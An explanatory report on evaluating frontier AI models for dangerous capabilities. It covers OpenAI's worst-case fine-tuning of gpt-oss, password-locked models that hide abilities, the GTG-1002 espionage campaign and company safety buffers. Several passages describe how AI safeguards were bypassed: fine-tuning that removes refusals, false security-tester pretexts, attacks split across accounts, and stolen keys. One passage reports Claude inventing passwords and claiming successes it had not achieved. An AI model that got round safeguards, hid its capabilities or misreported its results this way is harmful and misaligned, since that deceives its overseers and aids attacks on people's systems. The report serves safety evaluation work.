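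Researchers also disagree about what these costs mean for AI progress in general. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that graphs of rising time horizons leave out the cost of the work. He estimates that the number of tokens a model generates per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost may not stay high for long, because the price of reaching any given capability falls quickly.

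For a model already in use, the most relevant figure is probably the smallest one, the decline of about 7% a year in individual models' list prices in Zhu's data. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more for a similar price. Someone who waits for cheaper tokens will therefore usually end up with a newer model, which its developer can test separately. Open-weight models may be different, since anyone with the weights can run them on better hardware or with more efficient software. List prices also leave out discounts.

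### Choosing a large enough budget

AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It recommends publishing how capability changes across the whole range of budgets, so that readers can see whether a low score reflects a weak model or a small budget. Many developers and benchmark operators publish too little for readers to tell. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources and found that 42 gave no token limit.

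To avoid paying for tokens that add nothing, AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", a budget large enough that the model no longer solves harder tasks when it gets more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used a similar test for overall success rates. They measured how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget and converted this to points per tenfold increase:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half of it) / log₁₀(2).

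They counted a g below 1 point as a plateau. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 60.2% at 50 million, g is about 0.7, so a larger budget would probably add little. If it scores 62% at 50 million, g is about 6.6, and the tester should keep increasing the budget. None of the ten models had plateaued by this standard on AISI's hacking tasks at 50 million tokens. Testers also have to repeat the check for each new model, since MIRI found that the largest useful budget has grown over time.

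Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, a small-budget run costs $1 and succeeds 5% of the time, so each success costs $20. A medium-budget run costs $4 and succeeds 25% of the time, for $16 per success. A large-budget run costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, for about $33 per success. AISI suggests that testers can choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, which here is the medium one. That gives a good estimate of what a cost-conscious criminal would do, but it can miss what a determined one could achieve with a larger budget, which in this example succeeds more often.

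Testers could save much more if they could predict long runs from short ones. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues modelled how many tokens an agent needs for each task instead of fitting one curve to the overall score. They could tell successive generations of models apart with only 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation takes 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each. But their method was much less useful for predicting which tasks a new model would solve for the first time, and they concluded that testers will have to keep increasing their budgets.

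## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study before releasing gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't restrict the model if a later test gives worrying results, so it has to work out before release what other people might do with it. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers acted as a well-funded attacker and fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

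Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker would not use the released version. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to strip the safeguards from open-weight models.

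### The simulated attacker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to that level. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from High in that category and they expected fine-tuning to add little.

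The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can collect specialised training data but can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers simulated the attacker using OpenAI's own most effective training methods, so the simulated attacker was probably more skilled than most real ones with the same budget.

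OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming its general ability. It then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on hacking with access to a command line. It did not release either version.

### Why testers fine-tune a model

Fine-tuning can make a model use abilities it rarely shows, while a prompt can only bring out what the model already tends to do. Testers normally can't check how well fine-tuning does this, because they don't know the model's true ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and several colleagues avoided this problem by making models with hidden abilities whose level they knew.

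*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how researchers hid a model's capabilities. They trained it to copy a strong model's answers when a password appeared at the beginning and end of the prompt, and a weak model's answers otherwise. The model would therefore seem weak to a tester who didn't know the password, which was an ordinary sentence asking the reader to pay attention. Most of the training prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so that the model would respond only to the right one.

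Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability. That supports using fine-tuning in dangerous-capability tests, although these models had only learned a habit and were not trying to protect it. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model produces. Braun, Jang and colleagues warn in *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities* that future models may be able to resist this training.

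### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
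|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
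| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments, using 52 unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | Worse | Significantly better |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it beat the expert baseline. Testing the released version would therefore have measured its refusals rather than its knowledge. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts on debugging protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that skill.

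SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. These are probably the cheapest parts for an attacker to copy, so someone with far less than a million dollars might get most of the gain. The score on one of the multiple-choice tests didn't improve when the researchers ran the model many times on each question and took the most common answer.

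OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material from the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data was not reduced this way. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker might not quickly gain much by adding biology data back. They did not test that directly, and they list further pretraining as one way their study could have underestimated the risk.

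### Results in hacking

The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks that required a sequence of steps.

Fine-tuning raised the score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3. In the simulated networks, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints.

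The methods that had helped in biology could add little here. The original model never refused these tasks, and the fine-tuned one didn't try the browser 74% of the time. It failed mainly because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as a general agent, which fits METR's finding that scaffolds add little to a model its developer has trained well.

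Wallace and colleagues also tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting the model choose among several possible actions at each step. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points. Simply retrying was more promising. They estimated the chance of at least one success in k attempts with the formula

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means that the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less. In an invented example with p at 5%, reaching a 75% chance takes about 27 attempts if they are independent and about 730 if α is 0.5.

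OpenAI's researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network probably couldn't. By this measure, the result is more reassuring about live intrusions than about finding flaws in open-source software.

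### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to review the method. METR (2025) describes its task as deliberately narrow. METR could recommend better elicitation or more tests if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days, but OpenAI did not ask whether it should release the weights. At first, METR saw a draft and some results from o4-mini, which OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way.

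METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR considered five of the six urgent ones implemented. Following METR's advice, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance and added training on similar problems.

The sixth request was for clear criteria for deciding when a model is High, and OpenAI only partly addressed it. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence together. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them with METR.

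The main argument is that fine-tuned gpt-oss should be below High because it was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. But METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. It had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests (all but ProtocolQA). Without the thresholds, an outsider can't tell how much gpt-oss would have to improve to reach High.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions. However, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper from its discussion of the missing criteria because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

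### The decision to release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

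That second finding comes from comparing the released gpt-oss, without a browser, with the other models as their developers released them. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its competitors, so when they compared the fine-tuned version with those models, they gave gpt-oss an advantage and underestimated what an attacker could do with the others. This makes the conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk more credible.

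An Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one general score also suggests that gpt-oss was not the leading open-weight model. On this index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and the version of Qwen3 that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scored 145.8, though the margins of error overlap.

Comparing each new model only with existing open-weight models can still lead to a dangerous release. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 50% and the best open-weight model scores 30%. If each new release scores two points more than the last, each developer can say that its model adds little, yet the tenth release reaches the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

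### Simulating enhancements instead of allowing for them

Under the margin rule, a developer measures its current model and leaves room for improvements it hasn't seen. OpenAI made some of those improvements itself and compared the result with the danger level. Fine-tuning raised the score on Gryphon Free Response from zero to above 20%, so a 10-point margin would have been far too small. The same margin would have more than covered the measured gain on the professional hacking challenges. OpenAI's approach has the advantage of revealing this difference, which a developer who chose one margin for both fields could not have known about.

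The fine-tuned score is still a lower bound, so it also needs a margin, but only for gains the simulation missed. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and listed reasons they might have underestimated the fine-tuned model's capabilities, but they did not set a margin.

OpenAI's training data were fairly small and patchy, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI also used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had found that agents are better at hacking when they can delegate parts of a task to other agents. An attacker in 2027 could also use training methods, data and cheaper computing that did not exist in August 2025.

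The assumed budget has a similar limit. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. A criminal could then download them without paying for the training. People had already posted "uncensored" versions of many earlier open-weight models. OpenAI's threat model did not cover an organisation with the start-up's resources, and METR was not asked to consider one.

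If any of this took gpt-oss past the High level, OpenAI could not undo the release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users also benefit from this permanence, because nobody can change or discontinue a model they depend on.

Much stronger open-weight models are free to download in late 2026, so an attacker has little reason to spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss. The greater risk now lies with those newer models, which OpenAI's study did not assess.

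### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an earlier closed model with about the same score as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. AISI did this for hacking with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

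Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, including one for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

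The estimates use different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the lag in hacking grew again between the summer and October. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' abilities, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Its figures describe the models roughly as released, whereas Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how capable an attacker could make one.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability when closed models are improving quickly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of AISI, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by the two institutes, Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot AI, outperformed GLM-5.2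 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the work.

Open-weight models have nevertheless passed o3, the model OpenAI used as its reference point. On Epoch AI's general index, o3 scores 147.3 and Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, and the index doesn't measure help with biological weapons. Still, a developer releasing a model of that level could no longer assume it was weaker than o3, even before any fine-tuning.

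The same concern applies to biology. OpenAI was already treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models had trailed by three or four months in biology too, one would have matched it before the end of that year, but neither AISI nor Epoch AI measured the lag in that field. RAND found the open-weight models it tested quite comparable to leading closed models, but Guerra stresses that information is only one small step towards an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials and then make, test and release the biological agent.

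AI models can already do some practical hacking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Fourteen months earlier, gpt-oss could not get through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, although that was a different kind of task.

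### Later worst-case studies

At least one other developer, the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has since reported a similar study of its open-weight model Inkling, released in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company reports that it fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case capabilities, ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

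This conclusion is again relative, and the models in the comparison were much stronger than those of August 2025. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions with their refusals suppressed but gives no dangerous-capability scores for them, so readers can't judge how close Inkling came to an absolute threshold. The company acknowledges that showing a model adds no new dangerous capability isn't enough. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make existing capabilities easier to misuse.

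Meta, by contrast, left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Even if that is true of the person who misuses the model, someone else may already have fine-tuned it and posted the weights.

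## An espionage campaign built on a released model

In September 2025, a month after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into the networks of companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the automated framework the group built around the model. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Most of what is publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic.

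### How the campaign worked

The group used Claude Code inside a larger scaffold it had built. The scaffold split each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate Claude agents and tracked progress over several days. It also connected the agents to security-testing tools, most of them ordinary open-source programs. Human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to intrusion, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take.

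Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences and by giving Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the group had also spread the tasks over many accounts and hidden where its traffic came from (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

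The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. A news report, *Chinese cyberespionage campaign targeted roughly 30 companies, foreign governments, Anthropic says* (2025), puts the number at up to four.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database and extracting its contents, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. According to Anthropic's announcement of the report, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude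 did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work, presented public information as secret discoveries and sometimes claimed to have succeeded when it had failed. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham added that the campaign mainly applied known methods on a large scale and used no fundamentally new techniques.

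Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. An automated system flagged the activity, and staff investigated. Over the next ten days they banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They could do this only because the group was using a model that ran on Anthropic's computers, not an open-weight model running on the group's own computers.

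The bans came too late for the organisations the group had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to these networks, and closing the Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from them.

### What the pre-release tests had covered

A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. If Claude's system card had described it as poor at hacking, the campaign would be evidence of a large elicitation gap. But Anthropic's report refers to the model only as "Claude", so readers can't tell from the report which version's card to check.

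Anthropic has described its hacking tests in general terms. Graham said his team gives models the same hacking tasks it might give a person. In 2023, models failed most basic tasks. By 2024 they could complete them reliably, and in 2025 they began to beat people in some competitions. Anthropic also said its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It had expected further progress, but said how quickly attackers used these capabilities at scale stood out.

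Anthropic's tests had shown a rising trend, but neither account says whether the tests included a framework like GTG-1002's, in which many agents worked at once and a person checked their results. An agent working alone may fail a test because it invents a password, but in the campaign an operator could discard the false result and send the agent back to work. Human review may also help explain how the group succeeded so soon after unaided agents had failed in OpenAI's simulated networks, although the models and networks were also different.

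The campaign also got past a safeguard that capability tests aren't designed to measure. Testers can check whether a model can scan a network and, separately, whether it refuses an openly criminal request. But GTG-1002's requests looked like ordinary security work. To cover this kind of misuse, a developer would have to test whether its safeguards can detect an attack split among many accounts.

### The dispute over autonomy

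Security researchers soon questioned how much of the campaign Claude had carried out by itself. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* covered these doubts.

Anthropic's staff supplied some of the best evidence for the sceptics. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the operation. He adds that a person had to review Claude's reconnaissance before it could try to break in. Klein described the campaign as "not fully automatic or fully agentic", although the announcement had called it the first documented large-scale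 cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

These statements are compatible if the 80 to 90% refers only to work done once the framework existed. Suppose people spend 200 hours building a framework, and a campaign then takes 100 hours of tactical work, of which the model does 85. The model does 85 of the 300 total hours, or 28%. If the group runs ten such campaigns with the same framework, the model's share rises to 850 of 1,200 hours, or 71%. If another group downloads the finished framework, the model's share is close to 85% from its first campaign. The human share therefore depends heavily on whether each attacker has to build its own framework.

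Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated its percentage, and its statements apply the figure to different things. The report refers to tactical work and to total effort, while Graham told Congress that Claude had automated 80 to 90% of the tasks. Measured by time, an operator's two-minute decision to attack counts for little, but it may matter more than an hour of scanning.

Other critics objected that Anthropic had published too little to check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders can look for in their networks. He added that the techniques were standard and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really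 sped up and how often people had stepped in.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators privately to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This answers part of Beaumont's complaint, since some defenders could act on the information, but it doesn't help outside researchers verify the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

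The company also had something to gain from the story. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* argued that the disclosure advertised how capable Claude was. Graham used the case in Congress to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China and more government testing of models. These incentives are a reason to want the evidence behind the percentage, though they don't make the account false. If the company had wanted only to impress customers, it could have left out the invented passwords.

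Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model when it could have built something privately. She suggested that the hackers wanted publicity, but they worked to hide their traffic, which makes this less likely. Graham said the group needed the best technology available, which was American.

Even if Anthropic's figures are right, they don't show how much the framework added to Claude's abilities. Nobody has published results for the same group working without Claude, or for Claude attacking the same targets without the framework. The campaign shows that capable outsiders build such systems around released models and use them to get into real networks. It also shows that a developer who monitors its service can end an attacker's access, though in this case some of the damage had already been done.

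### Similar systems in 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic said that the method had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, notes that anyone can now download frameworks that reproduce much of the same scaffolding. Attackers who use them can skip most of the step that Klein had called the hardest.

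In one case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Besides using AI agents to attack, the group had them monitor whether security products had detected its malware and rewrite the malware if so. People stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions that controlled this process.

Attackers have also made account bans less effective by using stolen keys to access AI services. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole such keys from their victims and ran further attacks through one of the keys for about three weeks. A developer can still see requests made with a stolen key, but they appear to come from a legitimate customer.

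Anthropic found attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but found no hacking operations that used the more capable Fable and Mythos models. The attackers it found had therefore done considerable damage without its strongest models. Anthropic credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing the model's ability to do harmful hacking tasks. It described the operations it considered most notable among those it detected, so they don't show how common such attacks are or how many it missed.

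### Matching a newer model with older ones

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Mythos Preview* says Anthropic hoped they could secure important systems "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available". Several groups then tried to show that older or smaller models could already find the same flaws with the right software around them.

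AISLE, which sells an automated system for finding and fixing software flaws, ran one of the first tests. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small open-weight models recovered much of Mythos's analysis, and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. According to *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum post that quotes the main results, all eight models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

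But AISLE had first isolated the relevant code, so most of the search was already done. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, and a model recognises the flaw but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. The model would look perfect if it were tested only on the flawed function, but on the whole codebase it would also raise about 500 false alarms. A good scaffold might check and discard those alarms, but AISLE's test of isolated code doesn't measure how well one would.

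Another security company, Semgrep, made the models do more of the searching. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Semgrep ran several models in Claude Code, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Semgrep gave them tools and told them to look for vulnerabilities in the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. None of the models correctly identified either flaw in any trial.

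The security company Vidoc tested the same two models and got a different result. Its study, *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, concludes that the main building blocks are already available to the public, although using them reliably is still difficult. According to an automated web summary of the study, Vidoc used an open-source coding agent with a standard two-step process. It reproduced the findings in FreeBSD, OpenBSD and Botan, a cryptography library, but had only partial success with two other programs.

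Semgrep's and Vidoc's results could differ because of their scaffolds, since both companies tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on flaws in the same two operating systems. The difference could also come from the prompts, the number of attempts or how much each company told the models about where to look. Someone would have to run both scaffolds with the same instructions and budget to find out.

In *Beyond Fable*, the security research company SRLabs tested whether a small model could replace a large one for reviewing code. An open-weight Qwen model on a laptop produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6 on a financial app and a voting app, "but only with the right scaffolding". A similar number of findings doesn't mean that the two models' findings were equally likely to be correct or equally serious.

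All these tests are about finding flaws, but an attacker also has to exploit them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* contrasts the replications with Mythos Preview's ability to build working exploits by itself and take over simulated company networks. A small model that can explain a flaw in an isolated function is still far from doing that. The comparisons are also self-reported, mostly by people who work for companies that sell security products or services. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it benefits if customers believe Mythos can do things other models can't.

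*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes a test in August by the developer of IronCurtain, an open-source framework for running agents. He reports that his specialised workflow reproduced Mythos's findings and also discovered previously unknown flaws in important software. The new flaws are stronger evidence than the reproduced ones because a tester can't point the model towards an answer that nobody knows. He used Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1, all already publicly available.

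## Safety margins and retest intervals in company frameworks

Outsiders will build new software around a released model, so a developer that knows this has to decide how far below a danger threshold the model must be at release and when to test it again. Several companies have published their answers in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, as the first of its kind. The original version had a numerical safety margin and fixed retest triggers, but the July 2026 version gives no figure for the margin and has a looser retest schedule.

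### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

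The definition of ASL-3 already allowed for some enhancements. A model qualified if it had the dangerous capability immediately, or if someone could bring it out with post-training techniques that cost less than 1% of the original training. For a model that cost $50 million to train, the limit would be $500,000. Most of the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues cost less than 1% of the original training.

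Anthropic also added a safety margin, aiming to design tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. It would repeat the tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Suppose the trigger is 1 and the danger threshold is 6. A model just below 1 passes the test and continues training. By the next test it can be just below 4, which leaves a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. That margin has to cover any training during the tests and any capability the testers failed to elicit. If they missed enhancements worth a factor of 2, the model could actually be close to 8 by the next test, past the threshold.

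Anthropic's tests of autonomy used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as building a simple worm that spreads between unprotected practice machines. Anthropic set a low pass mark, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. The evaluation triggered if the model passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without difficulty.

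If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of passing a task in ten tries. With the policy's five example tasks, it would need to pass three, and it has about a 77% chance of doing so. The low pass mark therefore catches many unreliable models, but it would miss this one nearly a quarter of the time.

Anthropic set a generous spending limit of roughly $1,000 per attempt, about the cost of an expert's working day, and planned to raise it to allow for known improvements it had not yet implemented. By comparison, AISI's hacking runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average in 2026. A person would also read the transcripts to find failures caused by the test software.

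Anthropic also planned for discovering after release that it had tested a model badly. If the model turned out to be able to pass the dangerous-capability tests, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

### How long the buffer lasts

A buffer expressed as a multiple of effective compute can be converted into time. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a buffer of size B lasts

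ln B / ln g years.

The table applies this formula to several growth rates. The last column shows how long the remaining factor of 1.5 would last for a model that had just missed the trigger and then grown fourfold.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Sixfold buffer lasts | Fourfold retest falls due after | Remaining factor of 1.5 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 15 months | 4.4 months |
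| 4 times | 1.3 years | 12 months | 3.5 months |
| 9 times | 0.8 years | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 10 times | 0.8 years | 7.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 81 times | 0.4 years | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |

The ninefold rate comes from an illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple. The same illustration gives 81-fold growth as an example of AI progress at double speed, but neither figure is a measurement.

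Most of these rates describe a company's newest models, which benefit from larger training runs as well as better methods. A released model's weights stay the same, so only enhancements use up its buffer. Anthropic informally estimates that enhancements triple efficiency each year, which corresponds to the first row. At that rate, a model that only just passed its test would cross the danger threshold after about 20 months, even if the testers had missed nothing, and customers may still be using it then.

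The formula assumes steady growth, but a new scaffold can cause a sudden jump. If Davidson and colleagues' tenfold estimate for the LATS agent were right, that one program could have used up the entire sixfold buffer as soon as its developers published it. Kapoor and colleagues' results imply much lower values, 1.6 to 2.6, at which LATS would have used up between a quarter and a little over half of the buffer on a logarithmic scale.

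### Why a scaffold may leave effective compute unchanged

A retest trigger based on effective compute can completely miss gains from better scaffolding. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train a model of the same capability without any improvements in training techniques. One way to track it was by cross-entropy loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes the probability p that the model gave to each correct next token in a test set, calculates −ln p, and averages the results. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.8 gives 0.22. The tester can then estimate how much compute it would take to reach the same average loss without the improved training techniques.

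A scaffold doesn't change any of these probabilities, because they depend only on the model's weights. Naptime made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting buffer overflows but left the model's loss unchanged, so a fourfold trigger based on loss would not have required a new test.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines effective compute in a way closer to the capabilities that matter. A K-fold increase is the improvement on relevant tasks that K times the training compute would bring. But Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining, on data such as code and science, and outsiders build scaffolds long after pretraining ends.

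The company acknowledged that it had no metric for gains from fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds. It therefore used calendar time instead, which treats six months with a major advance in agents the same as six months without one. The compute-equivalent gain could in principle serve as a metric, but its estimates vary too widely.

### The 2024 revision

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval for enhancements from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. This trade-off is real, since a hurried test with a weak scaffold can leave a larger elicitation gap than a careful test three months later.

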